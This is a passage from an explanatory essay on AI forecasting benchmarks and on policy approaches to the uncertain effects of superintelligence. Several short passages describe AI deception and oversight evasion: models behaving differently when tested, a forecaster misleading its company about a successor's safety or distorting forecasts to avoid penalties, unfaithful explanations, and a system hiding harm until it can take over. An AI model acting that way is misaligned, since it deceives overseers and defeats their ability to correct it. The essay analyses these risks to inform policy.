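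The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220, which is slightly better. ForecastBench then converts these figures into a "Brier Index", on which higher is better. Dominus gives the values for August 2026:

| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the market price | 51.5 |
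| The same models, with the market price | 68.1 |
| The market price, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

A forecaster could therefore do fairly well by copying the price in the question. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each looked better than the price when tested alone.

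Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, but these 39 mostly did not. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute says its results are more consistent with parity between AI and superforecasters than with an AI lead, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

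On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, while the contest was still running.

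The cup has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, so luck matters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, over fifty questions, a forecaster with a lot of random error in her probabilities beats a perfect forecaster 24% of the time.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team scored −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The summer difference could easily be due to chance, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

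### Training, testing and leaked answers

Most AI forecasters are general language models with extra software around them. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards anything irrelevant or outdated. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Some developers also train a model on questions whose outcomes are already known. The model makes many forecasts, a program scores them against the outcomes, and training makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that scored well. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that this kind of training raised one freely available model to the level of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a test on past questions.

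Developers often correct the resulting probabilities too. A common method, Platt scaling, adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

log(new odds) = *a* × log(old odds) + *b*

The developer chooses *a* and *b* to fit past results. If a model's past forecasts were too close to 50%, *a* might be 1.5 and *b* zero. A forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, then becomes 4^1.5 = 8 to 1, or 89%. This correction can change whether a model outperforms human forecasters. In one study of 177 past questions, it improved a model's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. But the researchers had corrected only the model's forecasts, and the model had no advantage on another set of questions.

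Testing a model on past questions gives quick results, but the answers can leak. The model may have learned about the event in training, or a search engine may return an article with the wrong date. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcome.

A fairly small leak of answers can matter a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports a score of 0.102 for a leading model, with superforecasters ahead by 0.017 (lower is better). If that model had found the answers to one typical question in six and scored zero on them, its average would have fallen to 0.085, erasing the gap. This objection doesn't apply to ForecastBench or the Metaculus contests, because nobody knows the answers when the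 forecasts are due.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models can also predict some results in social science. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. In such an experiment, researchers might show half the participants an article about immigration and then ask everyone for their views.

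Hewitt and colleagues described different participants to GPT-4 and asked how each would answer with and without the article. They used the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, so the result probably isn't explained by answers in GPT-4's training data.

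GPT-4 was worse at predicting the size of the effects, which it tended to exaggerate. A correlation can be high despite such exaggeration. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. A government could use these predictions to choose the best message, but it would expect twice the actual benefit. GPT-4 was also much less accurate on nine very large studies that each compared many treatments.

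Predicting individuals is harder still. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins", language models given a real person's earlier survey answers and prompted to answer new questions as that person would. Across 19 studies, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2.

All of these experiments make a small change in a familiar society. The models were trained on a great deal of text by people much like the participants, but nobody has yet written about living with superintelligence from experience.

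### Questions unlike the ones they have answered

Forecasts about superintelligence are mostly conditional, since they concern what would happen if someone built it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute expect the systems to improve gradually and are preparing a better test.

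Even a correct conditional forecast may not help a government decide what to do. Suppose unemployment is usually high after governments ban layoffs caused by AI. The ban might cause unemployment, or governments might pass bans because unemployment is already rising. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test whether AI systems can tell these two explanations apart. In the game, unlike in a real country, researchers can return to a saved point, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure its true effect.

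AI itself has been unusually hard for AI systems to forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One explanation is that progress on different tasks is related, so the many errors are really one large mistake that may not recur. Another is that base rates predict AI progress poorly and theories about how AI improves with scale predict it better. Asking a system to assume fast progress doesn't fix the problem. According to researchers at the institute, the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

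Training AI systems to answer long-range questions is also difficult, because developers can't wait decades for the outcomes. Habits that improve short-range forecasts may even make long-range ones worse. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of assuming that things will change more slowly than they seem likely to, which works well for the next few months but may work badly for the next few decades. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, so it doesn't test long-range forecasting. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks people are still better at forecasting several years ahead, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

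### Trusting a forecast that nobody can check

Anyone who relies on an AI system's past forecasts to trust its prediction of an unprecedented event has to judge whether its skill will carry over, as they would with a human forecaster.

Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 90% chance that most people will be better off ten years after superintelligence arrives. The forecaster is well calibrated on ordinary questions. Without its forecast, we would say 20%. If we think there is an even chance that its skill carries over, and would keep our own estimate if it doesn't, our new estimate is:

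0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%

Another thousand correct forecasts about elections and oil prices would make us more confident in its calibration on such questions, but would hardly change the even chance. A good record on earlier surprises, such as the first large effects of AI on employment, would be more informative.

People could also examine the reasoning behind a forecast. AI forecasters can give their sources and calculations, and a person can check many of these even if she couldn't have found them herself. But the explanation may leave out what produced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions, yet their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. If a forecast relied on concepts that people couldn't understand, even an accurate explanation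 might not help them check it.

Some checks on an AI system's forecasts don't require understanding its reasoning. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr (2023) proposed testing whether a superhuman model's answers are consistent with one another. They found that GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse over time, which is impossible. Such tests can show that some answers are wrong, but forecasts that pass can still be mistaken. Asking for predictions that resolve soon also helps. If a system forecasts mass unemployment within five years, its forecast of next year's job vacancies should differ from that of a system that forecasts no change, and economists can score both when the year ends.

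### When the forecaster has a stake

Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch uses its AI's predictions to bet from a portfolio that started at $100,000. Betting rewards accuracy, but it also gives the forecaster a financial stake in the outcome, which matters more when publishing a forecast can change that outcome.

The conflict of interest would be greater if a company asked its AI system whether the system's successor was safe to release. The company would profit from the release, and the system might have goals that the successor would advance or obstruct, which would give it a reason to mislead the company. A record of accurate oil price forecasts would be weak evidence of the system's honesty about its successor, because it had nothing to gain from being wrong about oil.

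The scoring could distort the forecast even if the system had no goal beyond its score. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the successor would cause serious harm, and that the company will cancel the release if the forecast is above 50%. An honest forecast of 30% leads to a release and an expected Brier penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecast of 90% leads to a cancellation, so it is never scored and incurs no penalty. A system trained to minimise its total penalty would therefore exaggerate the danger. If the company instead penalised the system for every cancelled release, the system might understate the danger.

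The company could ask AI systems from other developers, which would have less of a stake in the answer. But models trained on much the same text may miss the same things, and adding more models doesn't always improve the forecast. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten.

### Could forecasting ability keep up?

Optimists can reply that the same progress that makes AI harder to forecast also produces better forecasters. The trend so far supports this. The Forecasting Research Institute had extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, but it reported likely parity four months before that. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

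AI forecasts are also quick and cheap. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. If superintelligence made society change much faster, officials could ask for new forecasts every day instead of relying on one made a year earlier.

The trend might stop near the human level if the best forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, so even a large gain in skill looks small there. He gives about a 70% chance that AI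 forecasters will far surpass the best human forecasters. His reply is reasonable, because wars and elections have no organisers trying to keep the sides equal, but it doesn't show how much better forecasts could get.

Even if AI systems could forecast better than people, those available before superintelligence would be less capable than the system they had to forecast, so they would face a version of the problem people face now. A superintelligence could presumably do better, but its forecasts would come too late to inform the decision to build it. It would also have to predict a society containing many other systems as capable as itself. It might still predict broad results, such as total output, if it could do so without having to outwit those systems.

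The optimists would have better evidence if a forecaster predicted the effects of something new to it. Alexander suggests removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and asking it what happened next. For instance, researchers could train a model only on text written before 1950, describe the contraceptive pill or the computer to it, and ask how the invention would change work and family life. They could score its answers immediately and compare them with what people predicted at the time. They would have to keep later text out of the training data, and a few dozen inventions would still be a small sample.

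A second test has already begun, because AI is starting to affect things that AI systems forecast, such as wages and employment. If their errors don't grow as those effects do, their forecasting ability is keeping up. Errors that grow even as the systems improve would mean that society is becoming harder to predict faster than the systems are improving.

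## How can a society guard against effects it cannot forecast?

Governments will have to make some decisions about AI before anyone knows whether people or machines can forecast its effects. Several approaches to policy are meant to work without a reliable picture of life after superintelligence, but they all still require some foresight.

### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but can't tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission from the early years of the motor car that expected the worst problem to be dust from untarred roads. Traffic jams and exhaust fumes became serious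 only after cities had grown to depend on driving.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct. This advice may be hard to apply to superintelligence, because a system might hide harmful behaviour until it had left the laboratory, and correcting it might be impossible if it had gained enough resources to resist.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly about entrenched technology, but the evidence dilemma also includes entrenched policy, because a bad rule can be hard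 to remove too.

Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each, so reliable safety testing before release has become harder.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against disasters such as mass-casualty attacks. During the dispute over the bill, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal policy" should rest on strong evidence of the risks it addresses. They warned that major legislation might otherwise do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. A chatbot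 that only repeats instructions a criminal could easily find online, for example, poses little marginal risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said that regulation had to follow empirical evidence.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and technology companies employ or fund many of the researchers who measure them. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect warnings about the tenth. This example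 matters most for superintelligence, because an unprecedented disaster may leave no evidence before it happens.

Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. They quote S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison shows that an industry can abuse such demands, but not that everyone who makes them is wrong. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, but nobody has evidence of that quality about catastrophes from AI. Casper and colleagues add that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 signatories had ties to companies. The article should have told readers about these ties, but they don't refute its argument.

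The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance about a risk can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that the same ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

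One proposal lists 15 measures, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By the proposal's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and Britain and the United States had adopted one each. Many require companies to keep written records. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to record dangers, because an opponent can use the documents in court. If every developer had to keep such records, courts could compare one company's precautions with another's, which would give companies a reason to be careful.

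Casper and colleagues consider the cost of extra paperwork practically negligible next to the risks, but they don't measure it. Sarma and colleagues warn that compliance costs can favour large companies over startups and discourage research, and that nobody will ever be able to count the research that didn't happen. A reporting rule can reveal how today's systems behave, but not what an unbuilt system would do to wages or elections.

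The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency and an early-warning system, and say a register of capable models might help. They disagree with Casper and colleagues about how soon to make these measures compulsory. Current rules often apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that no solid evidence supports the chosen thresholds. Casper and colleagues answer that a badly placed threshold does little damage if developers who cross it only have to register their model.

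*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers, recommends that governments set up systems through which leading developers report evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, China, the European Union and the United States had begun to introduce such measures by early 2026.

### Precaution and robust plans

New evidence may come too late for a particular decision. Measures such as Lohn's Belief and Plausibility can show how little evidence supports a probability, but a government must still decide what to do. The oldest answer is the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Stronger versions would forbid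 an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because inaction has risks too. Halting AI research might prevent a disaster, but it might delay a cancer drug by ten years. The version in the Rio Declaration avoids this problem because it covers only cost-effective measures, but a government then has to estimate what those measures would achieve.

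Sarma and colleagues consider a more limited argument, that preparing too late for AGI would be far worse than preparing too early. If AGI arrived in the early 2030s, an unprepared country might face dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrived in 2050, a country that had prepared would have paid early for technical experts and testing facilities, which it could use anyway. They point out that this argument could justify almost any amount of spending, since every extra safeguard might prevent a catastrophe. They recommend looking for actions that are worthwhile in many possible futures.

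Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed a method for this, called robust decision making, for cases of deep uncertainty, in which experts can't agree on a model, on probabilities or on how to value the outcomes. Ordinary planning starts with a forecast and looks for the best policy if the forecast is right. Robust decision making starts with a policy and looks for the futures in which it fails:

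1. Planners choose some candidate policies and decide what would count as failure.
2. They use a computer model to try each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They find out what the failures have in common, such as low rainfall combined with fast population growth.
4. They change the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again.

Water planners in the American West have used robust planning successfully enough to make it a standard tool, because people who disagree about climate change can still agree that a plan fails if rainfall drops by a tenth. But these planners have good models of rivers and reservoirs, while nobody has a tested model of an economy with superintelligence in it, and a simulation can't reveal a failure whose cause is missing from the model. Genewein and colleagues call many of AI's social effects highly unpredictable and want researchers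 to map the range of possibilities more thoroughly. That would help robust planning more than improving estimates of which possibility is most likely.

### Choosing the smallest regret

A simpler rule, called minimax regret, needs no probabilities. The regret of a policy in a given future is the best payoff available in that future minus the policy's payoff. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the futures considered is smallest.

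Suppose a government can let developers proceed, can monitor them and intervene when certain triggers occur, or can halt development. The future may be safe, mixed or dangerous. The table gives invented payoffs, with regrets in brackets.

| Policy | Safe future | Mixed future | Dangerous future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 (0) | 8 (0) | −100 (100) | 100 |
| Monitor with triggers | 8 (2) | 8 (0) | −20 (20) | 20 |
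| Halt | 0 (10) | 0 (8) | 0 (0) | 10 |

Halting is the better choice here because its largest regret is 10, the most the government could lose in benefits. If monitoring worked better and limited the loss in the dangerous future to 5, its largest regret would be 5, and it would be the better choice. The same is true whenever monitoring keeps that loss below 10. A stricter form of precaution, under which the government adopts the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, would lead to halting in both cases, because it doesn't count the benefits lost by halting.

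So the government can't apply the rule without forecasting how well its safeguards would work, and the evidence for such a forecast is poor. Bengio and colleagues report that little is known about how well AI risk management works in practice, partly because few companies report incidents. Experts who attack a system to look for weaknesses may also miss some, so their failure to find a danger doesn't show that the danger is small. The zero for halting is also a forecast, because it assumes that every other country halts too.

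Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an irrelevant option can change the choice among the others. Suppose that, in the case where monitoring limits the loss to 5, we add a crash programme of defences with a payoff of −30 in the safe and mixed futures and 12 in the dangerous one. The programme's largest regret is 40, so the rule rejects it. But it raises the best payoff in the dangerous future from 0 to 12, which raises monitoring's largest regret to 17 and halting's to 12. The rule therefore selects halting again, although the payoffs of monitoring and halting have not changed.

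The rule also gives the dangerous future the same importance whether its chance is one in three or one in a billion. A government with even a rough range of probabilities can do better. If the safe and mixed futures are equally likely, and *p* is the chance of the dangerous one, the average payoffs in the original table are:

- Proceed: 9 − 109*p*
- Monitor: 8 − 28*p*
- Halt: 0

Monitoring has the highest average when *p* is between about 1.2% and 29%. An adviser who estimates *p* at 3% and another who estimates it at 25% could therefore both support monitoring, while an adviser who estimates it at 0.4% would let developers proceed.

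This calculation also gives the value of evidence. At *p* = 10%, monitoring has an average value of 5.2. A government that knew in advance which future was coming would proceed in the safe and mixed futures and halt in the dangerous one, for an average of 8.1, so perfect information would be worth 2.9. Reporting rules would provide much less information, but they could still be worth adopting if they imposed little burden.

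### Triggers for changing course

Monitoring helps only if a government knows what to watch for and how to respond. Sarma and colleagues suggest tying policy reviews to observable events. For example, officials who expect AGI to be decades away should reconsider if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

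They also separate plans that depend on when AGI arrives from those that don't. Expertise in testing AI would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the next few years make sense mainly if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers makes sense only if it isn't. Even policies that respond to economic data need early preparation. A government can wait for layoffs before it pays out more unemployment benefit, but it may need years to pass the laws and set aside the money.

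A government also has to set a trigger early enough to leave time for a response. Suppose that the length of task an AI system can complete doubles at a steady rate. The trigger should then be:

trigger level = danger level / 2^(response time / doubling time)

Suppose AI systems become dangerous when they can do a task that takes a person 320 hours, or eight working weeks, and passing a law takes 18 months. If the length of the tasks they can do doubles every four months, the government has to start work on the law when systems can do tasks of about 14 hours. If it doubles every three months, the figure is five hours. With either trigger, people would see little sign of danger when the government had to act, and a government that misjudged the speed of progress could be too late even if its trigger worked as planned.

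Some AI companies have made conditional promises of this kind. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these frameworks describe extra safeguards for models that reach certain capabilities. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what happens when a model crosses a threshold. When a developer decides that a risk is acceptable, nobody has an established way to check that decision before the model is released.

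Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single result led to a dramatic change in policy. Good thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means when a system crosses one. Sarma and colleagues therefore want triggers to prompt a reassessment without committing anyone to a particular action. This avoids mistaken automatic responses but makes delay easier. A company that has just spent a billion dollars on a model may find reasons to reinterpret the threshold it has crossed. A compromise would be to automate only a limited, temporary response, such as a 30-day pause before release, and leave the larger decision to people.

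### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience than on foreseeing dangers. They recommend improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source, through stronger cyber-defences, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better technical knowledge inside governments. They want many developers and defenders, and oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few approved companies, because one leak or bad decision at such a company could then affect everybody.

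The five-second trading pause during the stock market crash of May 2010 shows how a safeguard can work without a forecast. Violent price movements triggered it automatically, so its designers didn't need to know which program would cause trouble or when.

Resilience also depends on learning from failures. Aviation became safer because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed their aircraft. But this approach works only if a society can recover from its first serious failure. A plane crash leaves investigators, other aircraft and a working government, whereas a superintelligence that took control of power stations and armed forces might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Even a small chance of this adds up over repeated failures. If a society has ten serious AI failures, each with an independent 2% chance of being unrecoverable, its chance of recovering from all ten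 is about 82% (0.98¹⁰).

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that small failures would probably come first, because their diffusion thesis implies that people will be slow to hand over dangerous work to AI. That would give a society time to learn, provided the small failures resembled the large one, but they might not. For example, engineers would learn little from a chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a system that deliberately behaves well until it has a chance to take over.

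Some measures would help even in the worst case. An electricity grid that engineers can run by hand, for example, would give a hostile system less to seize. Halting development to avoid an unrecoverable failure also has risks, especially if a government could enforce the halt only with far-reaching surveillance. Resilience is therefore a good policy for harms that leave people in charge, and a useful supplement for the others. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that society will need greater resilience, including better detection tools and stronger institutions, alongside layered technical safeguards.

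### Looking back from an assumed future

*Proleptic Epistemology for Societal Impacts of AGI*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes that researchers assume some future has already come about and ask what that reveals about the present, rather than look forward at all. Prolepsis means treating a future event as if it had already happened, as when someone calls a condemned prisoner a dead man. The paper argues that forecasting, scenario analysis and risk assessment overlook the conditions that make a great change possible, because those conditions seem ordinary to the people living with them.

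The paper applies this to power structures, the need for human labour, popular sovereignty and political agency. It argues that forecasters treat the loss of each as a separate risk, but that in retrospect these losses appear as stages of one process that ends when those in power no longer need the people they govern.

To illustrate the method, suppose that by 2050 a government gets nearly all its revenue from taxes on AI companies and uses machines in place of civil servants and soldiers. It no longer depends on its citizens' taxes or labour, so they can't put pressure on it by striking or refusing to serve. A historian looking back would notice facts that seemed unremarkable in 2026, such as how much of the state's revenue came from wages and how many of its services ran on three companies' computers. Researchers can check such facts today without predicting anything.

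Calling facts about the present "preconditions" or "stages" involves a prediction, because a precondition makes a later event more likely and a stage leads to the next one. If cheap AI instead made ordinary people richer and more independent of both employers and governments by 2050, a historian of that world would pick out other features of 2026, such as freely available models and the hundreds of millions of people who used AI each week. Both sets of features exist now, and looking back from two imagined futures can't show which matters more, because each historian already knows the outcome.

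Deciding between them requires ordinary reasoning about probability. Suppose a researcher gives the first future a 10% chance. She then learns that a few companies own most of the computing power, which she would expect in 90% of histories that lead to that future and 80% of those that don't. Her estimate should rise only to about 11%, because this fact, however significant it seems in retrospect, would be nearly as common if nothing went wrong.

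Forecasters can see at least some of these connections. The psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why, is already a common planning exercise. In 2025, Jan Kulveit, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and several colleagues used conventional, forward-looking reasoning to argue that people's losses of influence over the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another. Duvenaud said the same year, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI.

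Assuming a future also requires describing it. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends speculation about AI within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and society. At the start of the essay, he leaves open whether truly transformative AI lies inside this horizon. If it lies outside, people can't describe the future that the proleptic method requires them to look back from, just as MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could not describe the wheel without inventing it.

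The method can still help identify what to investigate. A government that noticed its dependence on three computing companies could ask what would happen if one of them failed or doubled its prices. It might then decide to find a fourth supplier, whatever it expected to happen by 2050.
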